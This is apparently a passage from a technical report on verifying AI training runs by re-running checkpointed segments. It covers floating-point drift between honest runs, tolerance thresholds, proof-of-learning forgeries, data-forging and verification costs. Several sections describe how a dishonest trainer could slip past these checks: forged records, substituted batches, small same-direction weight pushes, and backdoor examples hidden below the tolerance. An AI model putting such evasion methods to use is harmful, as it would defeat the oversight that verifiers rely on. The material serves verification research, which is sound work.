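Adam gives each weight its own effective learning rate by dividing a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A weight with tiny gradients can therefore move about as far as one with large gradients, so a rounding difference of a given size matters more where gradients are small. At the first step, Adam moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient. If rounding flips the sign of a gradient near zero, the two runs can move that weight in opposite directions.

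Both running averages also carry differences into later steps, so *d* must include the optimizer state as well as the weights. Kwok and colleagues found in experiments with image networks that training with Adam was less stable than training with plain gradient descent on random batches.

Rounding weights to low precision turns many tiny differences into a few large ones. Neighboring BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. If two weights in this range differ by 10^−7 before rounding, they almost always round to the same number. About once in 78,000 cases, a rounding boundary lies between them and they end up 0.0078 apart. In a model with a billion such weights, about 13,000 would differ by that much. The average difference would still be 10^−7, but the root mean square, which gives large differences more weight, would be about 280 times as large.

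Trainers commonly keep an FP32 copy of the weights for the optimizer to update and use a BF16 copy for matrix multiplications. Small differences between runs then survive in the FP32 copy and occasionally make a BF16 weight round to a different value. Checkpoints need to contain the FP32 copy, because if the verifier restarted from BF16 weights, rounding alone could change each weight by up to 0.4%.

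### Measurements on language models

*DASH* gives an idea of how much new difference one kernel can add. It measures the largest deviation of any gradient entry from a reference result in each of ten backward passes of attention on identical inputs. With atomic additions, this deviation averaged 0.00024 without a causal mask and 0.00049 with one. Deterministic kernels gave no deviation. These averages are almost exactly 2^−12 and 2^−11, so they are probably single rounding steps in BF16 gradients. They describe the worst entry in each pass, and most entries would differ by less.

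*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a 2026 paper mainly about safety training, includes some of the best measurements of how far honest runs drift apart. The researchers started three runs of a one-billion-parameter model from the same weights, with the same seed, code and type of GPU, but no deterministic settings. They measured the relative distance between two runs, which is the length of the difference between their weight vectors divided by the length of one of the vectors. After one step, the relative distance was 0.0000025, and at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed. After 100 steps, it was 0.019 for two runs on the same machine and 0.020 for runs on different machines.

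The distance grew 7,600-fold in 99 steps, equivalent to steady growth of about 9% per step. But trainers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start, which also makes new differences larger, so these two measurements are not enough to determine how fast existing differences grew.

None of this was visible in the training log at first, because the loss was printed to only four digits. The printed values first differed between steps 7 and 26, depending on the pair of runs. A verifier who compared only the logged losses would have concluded that the early steps were identical.

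The researchers also repeated the training of a 150-million-parameter model released by another group. At step 1,250 of 38,157, two of their own runs with the same seed were 1.12 apart. Runs with different seeds were 1.41 apart, the distance between two equally long vectors at right angles. Honest runs had therefore lost most of their resemblance by about 3% of the way through training. The distance to the released run with the same seed was 1.15, although the other group had used a different type of GPU and possibly different library versions. By that stage, changing the hardware added little to the drift that ordinary nondeterminism had already caused.

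Srivastava and colleagues found much less drift. With ordinary FP32 training, the distance between models trained on different GPU types grew steadily. Over ten pairs of models, the average distance between weights was 1.1 when the GPU changed and 133.2 when the data order changed.

Two differences between the experiments may help explain this. One of Srivastava and colleagues' two tasks was fine-tuning an existing language model, and pretrained networks are usually more stable than randomly initialized ones. They also trained in FP32, which introduces smaller rounding differences than BF16. A verifier therefore cannot assume that the drift typical of one experiment will be typical of another kind of training.

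### Early and late in training

A single bit can change the course of training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image-recognition network twice. The only difference between the runs was one starting weight, which they changed by the smallest amount FP32 allows. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.3 points after two, and 10.4 points after three. By the end of training the gap had almost closed, with accuracies of 90.0% and 90.1%.

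They then trained 100 networks, each with a different one-bit change. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% for networks with entirely different starting weights. A small language model gave a similar result. Linear models, whose loss has no downward curvature, never moved noticeably apart after a one-bit change, as the recursion predicts for a suitable learning rate. A single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

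Kwok and colleagues tested how the timing of a small change during training affects the final network. They trained pairs of image networks with deterministic kernels, the same data order and the same random draws, so pairs left unchanged stayed identical to the last bit. They slightly altered one network in each pair at a chosen point in training. After training, they measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A barrier means the networks have settled in different low-loss regions.

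Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when the researchers made them just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a very large change, about 10% the size of the network's starting weights, still produced a barrier. A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network made training more stable but did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

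Summers and Dinneen saw a much slower decline. They kept training identical at first and then let some source of randomness vary. Final accuracy varied almost as much when they did this after 50 of the 500 passes as when they did it from the start. Kwok and colleagues made only one change, so *e*(*t*) was zero from then on, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end. A verifier's rounding also adds a new difference at every step, so the verifier can't assume that late segments are safe to make long.

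Kwok and colleagues' results also show the limits of the worked case. The distance between weights did not grow exponentially over training, and it followed nearly the same curve whether the initial change was small or large. The recursion may describe a short early phase, after which the runs are too far apart for it to apply. This is another reason for a verifier not to use the recursion to predict the outcome of a long re-run.

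### Choosing the length of a segment

Short segments require many checkpoints. The FP32 weights and Adam state of a one-billion-parameter model take up about 12 GB. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take about 0.8 TB over a run of 69,369 steps, the length of the one-billion-parameter runs above. Saving them every ten steps would take about 83 TB.

A trainer whose own runs are repeatable can store far less. It can hash the state every ten steps, keep a full checkpoint every thousand, and exactly recreate any missing checkpoint when the verifier asks for it. With nondeterministic kernels, the recreated checkpoint would not match its hash. Determinism on the trainer's machine therefore helps even if the verifier uses another type of GPU and will never get identical bits.

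The trainer can also save checkpoints more often where drift is fastest. The first 0.5% of the run above is about 350 steps, so saving every tenth step there would add only 35 checkpoints, or about 0.4 TB. Later in the run, the trainer could measure drift by running a few segments twice, and shorten later segments if the difference grew too quickly.

How much the drift matters depends on how far honest training moves the weights during the segment. If the weights move by 0.01 and honest runs differ by 0.000001, the verifier can easily tell real training from a segment that the trainer skipped. If honest runs also differ by 0.01, the verifier can learn little from the comparison about whether the training took place.

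### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a rounding difference can change the training data. The model learns from answers it generates, and a difference in the last bits can change an answer from some token onward. The two runs then train on different texts, so *e*(*t*) grows larger than a rounding error.

Yang and colleagues point out that the mismatch between the training and generating programs also distorts the update, which weights each token by the ratio of the probabilities the two programs give it. This ratio should be 1 before the first update. But if rounding makes the training program return 0.51 where the generating program returned 0.50, the ratio is 1.02, and the update treats the rounding difference as a change in the model.

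Floating-point nondeterminism can change a model's finished answers substantially. Yang and colleagues cite tests of a seven-billion-parameter model in which differences in batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation together changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points and the length of some answers by thousands of tokens. These tests did not track the weights of two reinforcement learning runs, so how fast such runs drift apart is less certain than for ordinary training. If the verifier uses the trainer's saved answers, the gradient calculation should drift much as it does in ordinary training.

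### Distances between weights, outputs and scores

A verifier can compare two models' weights, their outputs on the same inputs, or their scores on a benchmark, and these comparisons can disagree.

Models with very different weights can behave alike. For example, swapping two neurons and all their connections changes the weights but not the output. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of pretrained image networks after slightly changing one network in each pair. The weights ended about 39 units apart, yet there was no loss barrier between them. Making the initial change 1,000 times as large increased the final distance only to about 40. In fine-tuned language models, they found little or no correlation between this distance and the size of the barrier.

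A weight distance therefore means little without a point of comparison. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), an early proposal for verifying training by re-running it, divides the distance between the original and the re-run by the average distance between two unrelated models of the same design trained on the same dataset. For the two 150-million-parameter runs, this ratio is 1.12/1.41, or about 0.8.

Measuring the distance between outputs instead of weights can change how large one effect looks relative to another. In Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, changing the data order moved the weights 121 times as far as changing the GPU did, but moved the outputs only 20 times as far. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network on a citation graph 1,000 times with identical inputs and one nondeterministic operation, and got 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar losses. When they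 ran the trained models deterministically, about 16% of the output numbers differed from those of a deterministically trained model, by an average relative difference of about four parts per million. Checking a hash of the weights would reject all of these honest runs, while comparing outputs would show that they are almost the same.

Differences between runs are even harder to see in benchmark scores, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The image networks with one-bit changes disagreed on about 1,060 of 10,000 test images, but their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points, or 21 images. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced different tokens on two types of GPU in 58% of calls, but its accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any configuration.

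### Why similar scores do not prove that a run took place

When a trainer claims to have carried out a particular run, the claim covers the run's data, steps and computing. Benchmark scores measure only how well the finished model performs, and many different runs can produce the same performance.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares an honest reproduction of a 150-million-parameter model with the released model that had the same seed. Their average scores across ten benchmarks differed by 1.3 times the standard deviation between runs with different seeds. Two unrelated runs would typically differ by about 1.4 times that standard deviation, so the shared seed had no visible effect on this comparison. This is only one pair of models, but the result is consistent with the large distance between their weights.

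They also trained a model with a seed the other group had never used. Its loss on new text was within about 0.05 standard deviations of the released models' average, and its benchmark average was within about 0.5. A trainer who had used a seed other than the declared one, or had copied another developer's model of similar quality, could easily have passed a test based on scores.

A verifier that required closer agreement would reject honest trainers. Before starting, the researchers decided that their reproduction's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, should stay within 1% of the released model's on eleven sets of text. The difference was up to 4.7% during training and 2.0% at the end. When they ran the same training again on their own GPUs, the two runs differed by up to 15.6% at one early checkpoint.

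Benchmark scores are also a poor way to detect deliberate tampering, because a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on every benchmark that doesn't trigger the backdoor.

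## Tolerance thresholds and forgery

A verifier who cannot reproduce the trainer's exact bits can accept any result that differs from the claimed one by no more than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, the verifier accuses honest trainers, and if it is too large, forged segments pass. Carefully measured tolerances have worked well against skipped training and swapped models, but they give much less protection against small, deliberate changes by the trainer.

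### False alarms and missed forgeries

Raising the tolerance makes the check reject fewer honest segments but accept more forged ones. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) proved that each training step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a required share of honest results, such as 99.9%. Each step also has a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen rate. If the first is larger than the second, no tolerance meets both requirements. The second depends on what forgers do, which the verifier can only guess.

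The number of false alarms depends on the number of comparisons as well as the limit. Suppose the verifier compares each of a model's 99 blocks of weights after each of 1,024 segments, making about 100,000 comparisons. If the limit is the 99.9th percentile of honest differences, one honest comparison in 1,000 exceeds it, so an honest trainer would set off about 100 false alarms. To expect only 0.01 false alarms per run, and so accuse about one honest trainer in a hundred, the verifier needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 10 million comparisons.

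A small set of honest test runs cannot establish such a rate. If *n* independent honest comparisons produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a rate that high would produce none about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million therefore takes about 30 million honest comparisons without a false alarm. After only a thousand, the true rate could still be 0.3%. The verifier could instead multiply the largest difference it has seen by a safety factor, but the choice of factor would be a guess about how large unseen differences can be.

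Two other approaches help somewhat. The verifier could tolerate a certain number of failures. If it expects 100 and failures are independent, an honest run will rarely exceed a limit of 150, but a forger whose tampering causes 20 extra failures would go unnoticed. The verifier could also repeat each failed comparison on another machine. If failures are independent and occur once in 1,000 comparisons, both runs will fail only once in a million. But if the difference comes from the type of chip or a library version, the second run will fail for the same reason.

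### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* proposes a way to settle disputes over stolen models. Someone who steals a finished model has its weights but no record of the training, so the owner can prove ownership by producing a training transcript with a checkpoint every *k* steps. The verifier re-runs segments of the training and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoints by distance instead of by hash.

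The tolerance *δ* has to satisfy

largest honest re-run error < *δ* < *d*_ref,

where *d*_ref is the distance between two unrelated models of the same design. The errors below are fractions of *d*_ref.

The scheme's original tests used two image networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 passes over 50,000 images. For ResNet-20, repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave 0.955, so an honest re-run ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model (an error of 1). With a checkpoint after every pass (390 steps), the error stayed well below 1. PyTorch's deterministic mode reduced ResNet-20's whole-run error only to 0.569 and did not help ResNet-50.

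The room for a tolerance is narrower than the full range between 0.001 and 1, because the upper end applies to a trainer who submits an unrelated model, and a forger would submit something much closer.

### Why a fixed limit fails

Fang and colleagues showed that records made with almost no training could pass verification. A fixed limit allows the same error in every segment, however far the weights moved. If the claimed and re-run changes are both far smaller than the limit, the difference between them is too, even when they point in opposite directions. These forged records passed for both image networks, even though the verifier checked every segment. A limit low enough to reject them would also have rejected honest segments.

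*Proof-of-Learning* also proposed saving computation by checking only the largest changes in each pass, on the assumption that forgeries contain large jumps. Fang and colleagues found that a forger can arrange for the verifier to pick genuine segments. A forger cannot do this if the verifier picks segments at random after the trainer has committed to the record.

Their remedy for the fixed limit is to scale it to the size of the change. If *g* is the claimed change in the weights and *g*′ the change the verifier gets, the segment passes only if

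‖*g* − *g*′‖ < *α* × min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖).

Suppose both changes have length 0.001 and point in opposite directions. They differ by 0.002, which is within a fixed limit of 0.01 but fails the scaled test with *α* = 1.

The scaled test also limits the angle between the two changes, to at most 60 degrees when *α* = 1 and less than 6 degrees when *α* = 0.1. Setting *α* to 1 stopped every attack known at the time, but 60 degrees is still a wide margin for a forger. An honest re-run of a short segment should agree much more closely, so the verifier can choose a smaller *α* based on measured noise. Fang and colleagues could not say how to find the best limit, or whether a forger could still pass it.

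Short segments also make forgery harder. An earlier attack by another group had worked with 100-step segments and a tolerance of 10% of *d*_ref. It failed when Fang and colleagues reduced the segments to 10 steps and the tolerance to 1% of *d*_ref.

### Different data, almost the same update

Unlike a thief, a trainer has a genuine training record to alter. To hide its use of copyrighted or forbidden data, it can keep every checkpoint and lie only about the examples. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that different batches can produce nearly the same average gradient, so a record with false data can pass a tolerance check. Their subject was machine unlearning, the removal of someone's data from a trained model. A trainer could use such a record to claim that it had never used that data. They conclude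 that a passing record shows only that the declared data could plausibly have produced the checkpoints. They do not present this as an attack on proof-of-learning, which assumes a thief without the record.

They also proved that a matching batch becomes almost certain to exist as batches grow. Averages over more examples vary less, so two large random batches from the same source have similar gradients. Using a hundred times as many examples reduces the typical variation by a factor of ten.

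The forger can replace only the unwanted example and keep the rest of the batch. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a mathematical analysis of such forgeries, also covers this case. Each example in a batch of *B* supplies 1/*B* of the average gradient. A typical OPEN-1B step used 1,152 windows of text, so each window supplied less than 0.1%. A window's effect on the update can be larger than that, because the other windows' gradients partly cancel.

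Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared these forgeries with real rounding noise. They repeated training steps on several types of network, including transformers, using tabular, image and text data. The existing forgeries often missed the claimed weights by several orders of magnitude more than honest re-runs did, so a verifier that had measured the noise and set its tolerance accordingly would have caught them. Earlier papers had called their forgeries indistinguishable from noise without making this comparison.

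Suliman and colleagues also examined whether a different batch could give exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, they wrote the problem as a system of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions, but a usable solution must also be valid data, such as an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255. They suspect that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for a model as simple as logistic regression, but have not proved it.

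According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues argue that floating-point operations are deterministic, so verifiers should allow no tolerance and treat any error as evidence of forgery. Suliman and colleagues reply that this is realistic only when the verifier has the original hardware and software. Emulation and exact sums now make zero tolerance possible in some other cases, though mostly for small models or short tests.

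### Tying the data order to the data

The forgeries that Thudi and colleagues describe depend on the trainer's freedom to choose which examples go into a batch. Choi and colleagues remove that freedom by deriving the random seed from the data itself. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number of its choice and hashes the result:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *s*_rand)

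Here *H* is the hash function, ∘ joins strings, and *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the examples. The seed *s* determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the trainer later changes a single bit of one example, the seed and the entire order change, so the declared data no longer fits the checkpoints. The 32-bit number lets an honest trainer run several experiments on the same data. A dishonest trainer can use it to try about four billion orders, but cannot predict which would help.

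A second test relies on the model having slightly lower loss on recent training data than on held-out text. Choi and colleagues measure this as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on a given training example. In training runs of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this difference was highest, on average, at the checkpoint right after the segment containing the example. Invented checkpoints between two real ones did not show this pattern. The effect was stronger in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

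The verifier can use the same measure to put an upper limit on how much data the trainer skipped. It measures how much each example's score rose during the segment and finds the value below which 10% of held-out examples fall. Examples the model trained on should rarely fall below that value, but about 10% of skipped ones should. If 1% of the declared examples fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 10% of the declared examples. When the verifier samples 1% of the data, these tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

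Memorization tests cannot reveal data that the trainer added without declaring it, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of one segment. The memorization test did not detect it, but the weights had moved unusually far, and re-running the segment exposed the addition. Their tolerance for re-runs is also relative, since they divide the re-run error by the average of the claimed and re-run changes.

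Each segment in that experiment had about 490 million tokens, so the addition was roughly 25 million. The method does not address much smaller additions, and Choi and colleagues say it cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying training data as unsolved, along with the related problem of showing that a trainer did not use a particular dataset.

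### A limit for every operation

The methods described so far compare whole sets of weights. TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, compares the output of each operation in a model, such as a matrix multiplication. It checks inference by a provider that runs a finished model for a customer.

TAO uses two kinds of limit. The first is a worst-case bound calculated from each operation's inputs. Yao and colleagues do not carry this bound from one operation to the next because it would soon become too wide to be useful. The bound has a strict version, based on the worst-case formula for sums, and a narrower one, which assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero. For a sum of *n* terms, the narrower version replaces *nu* with about 4*u*√*n*. With 4,096 terms in FP32, the strict factor is 0.00024 and the narrower one is 0.000015.

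The second kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and compared every pair of GPUs after every operation. For each comparison, they recorded the differences between output numbers at percentiles from the 1st to the maximum. They set the limit at each percentile to three times the highest value found there. A result has to stay below the limit at every percentile. If the limit is 0.000001 at the 50th percentile and 0.00001 for the largest difference, a provider who shifts every number by 0.000005 fails, although no shift exceeds the limit for the largest difference.

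For the two language models, these calibrated limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. For Qwen3-8B, differences between GPUs mostly ranged from 0.000001 to 0.00001, while the worst-case bounds mostly ranged from 0.001 to 0.01. For ResNet-152, an image network, the differences and the worst-case bounds were both typically around 0.00001.

A dispute begins when a challenger repeats the calculation and gets an output outside the calibrated limits. The two parties then narrow the disagreement to one operation, much as in Arun and colleagues' dispute search, but they look for the first output outside the limits instead of the first mismatched hash. When each round halved the range of operations, the search took 11 to 13 rounds on four models, including BERT-large, an older language model, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. If the provider's result for the operation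 lies outside the worst-case bound, the provider loses. Otherwise, a committee repeats the operation and votes, using the calibrated limits.

Yao and colleagues attacked three of the models. Their attacker knew the model, the input and the limits, and searched for small changes to intermediate numbers that would make the model give a different answer. The table shows how often this worked for the easiest targets, which were answers the model already scored close to the one it gave.

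| Model | Calibrated limits, tripled | Worst-case bounds, narrower version | Worst-case bounds, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

Under the calibrated limits, none of 1,250 attacks per model succeeded, and on average the attacks closed no more than 12% of the gap to the target answer. This is good evidence that this type of attack fails, though a better search might find one that succeeds. The result also depends on the committee having an honest majority. Two rival states may not find a committee they both trust, and would then have to rely on the worst-case bounds, which let some attacks through.

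Honest calculations triggered no disputes in 1,000 test inputs. By the earlier rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per input, far above 1 in 10 million. Yao and colleagues also checked how much their limits changed as they added inputs, but the percentiles they report are the 30th, 50th and 70th, and false alarms depend more on the highest ones. They acknowledge that a new chip or library version could push honest results outside the limits, so someone has to recalibrate after each change.

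### What training in 8 or 16 bits would change

Yao and colleagues discuss training only as a possible extension of TAO, in which the two parties would first find the earliest training step on which they disagree, and then the operation within it. They ran all their models in FP32, but large models train mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, where several of TAO's assumptions no longer hold.

The first problem is how the differences are distributed. BF16's unit roundoff is 65,536 times that of FP32, so if two GPUs start an operation from identical inputs and round the output to BF16, most of the numbers will match exactly and a few will differ by a whole rounding step, up to 0.8%. Suppose that at most 8% of the numbers differed during calibration. The limit at the 90th percentile would then be zero, and tripling it would still give zero. A new input for which 11% of the numbers differ would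 fail, even if the trainer was honest. Counting how many numbers differ, and by how many steps, would probably suit formats like BF16 better than percentiles.

TAO's worst-case bounds assume rounding to the nearest number, but many tensor cores drop the surplus bits, which rounds values toward zero. The narrower bound would not apply to these cores, because it assumes that rounding errors average zero. The worst-case formula would need different constants for each chip, especially in FP8.

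Training also adds operations and changes the numbers that go into them. TAO has worst-case formulas for 36 common operations in the forward pass. The backward pass includes long sums over all the tokens in a batch, whose terms often cancel, and gradients may shrink or grow greatly during a run. Limits calibrated on 50 inputs at one checkpoint could therefore be too tight at another, or too loose, like the fixed limit in proof-of-learning.

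An accepted rounding difference can change the choice between nearly equal options, such as two experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so these choices need their own rule. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to break such ties, which reduces the number of disagreements but does not eliminate them. The parties must also agree on what counts as a tie, and rounding can affect that too. If the rule applies to gaps below 0.001, one GPU may calculate a gap of 0.00099 and apply the rule, while another calculates 0.00101 and does not.

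### Statistical tests on generated text

A verifier can avoid many separate alarms by combining small differences into one overall score. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) does this for text that a language model generates. The model gives each possible next token a score, and common software adds random noise to these scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a seed, so a verifier that uses the same seed gets the same noise, and an honest provider's results can differ from the verifier's only through rounding.

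More than 98% of tokens matched in their tests. Where they do not match, the verifier measures how far the provider's token fell short of its own choice:

gap = (highest total) − (total for the provider's token)

If the verifier's top token has a total of 12.40 and the provider's token has 12.38, the gap of 0.02 could easily be due to rounding. If the provider's token has a total of 9.00, the gap is 3.40, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from trusted runs. Judging each batch of text rather than each token keeps false alarms manageable.

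Given one 300-token batch from the declared model and one from a model with weights compressed to 4 bits, the test gave the compressed model the more suspicious score over 99.9% of the time. A second version, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers, needed only two tokens but requires the provider to send extra data. It also cannot show that the model chose the text, because a provider could run the model over text from elsewhere and report the matching numbers.

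Accepting more types of hardware makes the test less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed both A100 and H200 GPUs for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, honest results varied more. The test still detected large deviations, but it detected the smallest one, a slight increase in the randomness setting, less reliably. It worked well again when both parties used the H200.

Such a test could help with reinforcement learning, where a verifier has to check that the model wrote the answers it trained on. The trainer would have to save the seed for each answer. But averages can hide rare changes, so a trainer who replaced one answer in 10,000 might pass. Karvonen and colleagues describe other scores that give rare, large gaps more weight.

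### Whether tolerance is safe

The case for accepting small differences rests on two premises:

1. The differences that the verifier tolerates are small.
2. Small differences cannot carry a harmful change.

If both premises hold, allowing a tolerance is safe. The first is reasonable for short segments with calibrated limits, but weaker for long ones, because honest runs drift further apart and the tolerance has to grow to cover the difference.

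The second premise can fail when small changes add up. The verifier starts each segment from the trainer's checkpoint, so it doesn't count deviations it accepted earlier. Honest runs of the one-billion-parameter model differed by 2.5 parts per million after one step. If the verifier checked all 69,369 steps and allowed three times that difference at each one, a trainer who always pushed the weights in the same direction could move them by up to 69,369 × 0.0000075 ≈ 0.52 times the length of the weight vector. Pushes in random directions would add up to only about 0.002 times that length, because their sum grows with the square root of their number.

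This is an upper limit for a simplified case, because it ignores how training responds to the pushes. Distance is also not harmful in itself, since honest rounding can eventually move a run just as far, though nobody chooses where it goes. A tolerance on weights lets a trainer adjust any of the numbers, while a rounding log and a careful auditor limit it to those near a rounding boundary.

A verifier can strengthen a tolerance check by looking for a common direction in the differences between the trainer's results and its own. Suppose a trainer adds a push in the same direction, one fifth as large as the honest noise, to each of 100 segments. No single segment looks unusual. But when the verifier adds up the 100 differences, the pushes sum to 20 times the noise in one segment, while the noise sums to only about 10 times because it partly cancels. Fang and colleagues also argue for checking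 direction as well as size. The test would need careful calibration, since chips that drop surplus bits produce honest errors with a common direction too. A trainer could vary the direction of its pushes to make them harder to find.

Training itself corrects some harmful pushes. If a push makes the model worse at predicting its training data, later gradients will tend to reverse it. But they provide little correction for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in that data.

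TAO's results offer some support for the second premise. Rounding errors did not grow systematically from one operation to the next, and attackers who could change many operations at once still failed under the calibrated limits. But those attackers had to change a particular answer within a single run of the model. In training, an attacker can spread changes over thousands of steps and choose the trigger, and each change stays in the weights.

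Backdoors that need few examples are harder to detect, because they may not require any accumulation. A thousand undeclared examples of 250 tokens each total 250,000 tokens, a hundredth of the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues detected. They would make up 0.05% of a segment of 490 million tokens. If the weights from honest re-runs of that segment differ by more than the examples change them, checking whether the distance between weights is within a tolerance will not reveal the examples.

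Shorter segments make the added examples easier to detect. If the trainer put all these examples into one step of about 490,000 tokens, they would make up a third of the batch, and a one-step check would almost certainly expose them. If it spread them over a thousand steps, each step would contain one extra example, or 0.05% of the batch. Detection would then depend on whether one example changes an update more than rounding does. The comparison by Suliman and colleagues suggests that it often does, at least for the networks and forgeries they tested. This is less certain for large models trained in 16 or 8 bits, because batches are bigger and rounding is coarser. The verifier must also check an affected segment, which is unlikely if the trainer tampered with only one.

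The second premise is therefore false as a general rule. Choi and colleagues cite work in which small changes to the weights could insert a backdoor. The weaker claim that a small difference cannot hide a large amount of missing or undeclared training is more plausible. That is enough for a verifier who wants to know how much training took place, but not for a client who fears a backdoor.

Exact re-execution would not remove backdoors either. If the declared data contains the harmful examples, an honest re-run reproduces the backdoor bit for bit. But exactness would force the trainer to include those examples in the declared data, where the verifier can search for them.

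## What a re-run check costs in total and who pays

Checking a training run by re-running parts of it takes extra computing, mainly because slower arithmetic lengthens every training step and the verifier has to repeat the sample of steps it picks. In a large run, a 5% slowdown therefore adds five times as much computing as re-running 1% of the steps.

### The bill for one large run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations on H100s. Each GPU can do about 10^15 operations per second in BF16, and 40% of that speed goes into useful work. The run then takes

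10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds,

or about 69 million GPU-hours. On 50,000 GPUs it would last 58 days.

| | Share of the original run | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 100% | 69 |
| Re-running a 1% sample at normal speed | 1% | 0.7 |
| Slowing all training by 5% | 5% | 3.5 |
| Making all training take 5.2 times as long | 420% | 292 |

A 5% slowdown is a cautious estimate for deterministic kernels on one type of GPU. The 5.2-fold slowdown is the smallest that OPEN-1B's developers measured for arithmetic that also gives the same results on other chips. The verifier would have to use the same slow arithmetic, so its 1% sample would take 3.6 million GPU-hours instead of 0.7 million.

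More generally, suppose training takes a fraction *a* longer, the verifier re-runs a fraction *q* of it, and each re-run takes *e* times as much computing as ordinary training. The total extra cost, as a share of the original run, is

*a* + *q* × *e*.

The two parts are equal when *e* = *a*/*q*. With a 5% slowdown and a 1% sample, that happens at *e* = 5, so emulating the trainer's rounding is cheaper than slowing all training if emulation costs less than five times the normal amount. With the same sample and a 5.2-fold slowdown, emulation is cheaper below *e* = 420.

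CPU emulation far exceeds both limits. Hawkeye, the emulator described earlier, is about 140,000 times slower than an H100 that trains at 40% of its peak speed. If an hour on Hawkeye's consumer processor counts as one GPU-hour, 3.5 million hours would emulate about 25 GPU-hours of training. That is less than two seconds of the run on 50,000 GPUs, and probably less than one step. CPU emulation is practical only for single operations, such as the last one left in a dispute.

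### What the 1% leaves out

A 1% sample is more useful if the run has many short segments. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps is split into 10,000 segments of ten steps each. A verifier who checks 1% of them, or 100 segments, has a 95% chance of catching a trainer who fabricated 3% of the run. The verifier would have to check about 2,600 segments, roughly a quarter of the run, to have the same chance of catching a trainer who fabricated only 0.1%, or ten segments.

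Checking short segments takes a lot of storage. A trillion-parameter model's FP32 weights and Adam state take up about 12 TB, so saving them every ten steps would fill 120 PB. A trainer with repeatable kernels can save fewer checkpoints and recreate the others by re-running training from the saved ones, but this can take more computing than the check itself. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, reaching the start of 100 random segments means repeating about 37% of the run, or 25 million GPU-hours. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the repeated share falls to about 4%, and the checkpoints fill 12 PB.

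The trainer pays for any slowdown and for storing or recreating checkpoints. Either side can pay for the re-run. To re-run 1% of the training at normal speed within the same 58 days, the verifier needs about 500 GPUs and a secure place to keep them.

Rival states may also want to repeat each check on several machines. Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes at least three separate systems, one trusted by the trainer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. If all three repeat the 1% sample, the total rises to 2.1 million GPU-hours. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

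### The four responses side by side

This table lists two versions of identical arithmetic separately because their costs differ so much. Every method also requires the trainer to give the data, code, settings and checkpoints either to the verifier or to a facility that reveals only the verdict.

| Response | Cost to trainer | Cost to verifier | Hardware the verifier needs | Further disclosure | What a checked segment can still hide |
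|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical arithmetic on the same chip | Usually a few percent or less | Sample at normal speed | The trainer's model of GPU | Software versions, kernels and GPU layout | No departure from the declared training |
| Identical arithmetic on different chips | Training takes 5–12 times as long | Sample at the same slow speed | Any chip the library supports | The library version and the order of sums between GPUs | No departure from the declared training |
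| Reconstructed rounding | A few percent or less, for deterministic kernels | Perhaps twice the normal time on a similar GPU, over 100,000 times on a CPU | A CPU, or a GPU that adds in the same way | Same as for the same chip, plus the code of custom kernels | No departure from the declared training |
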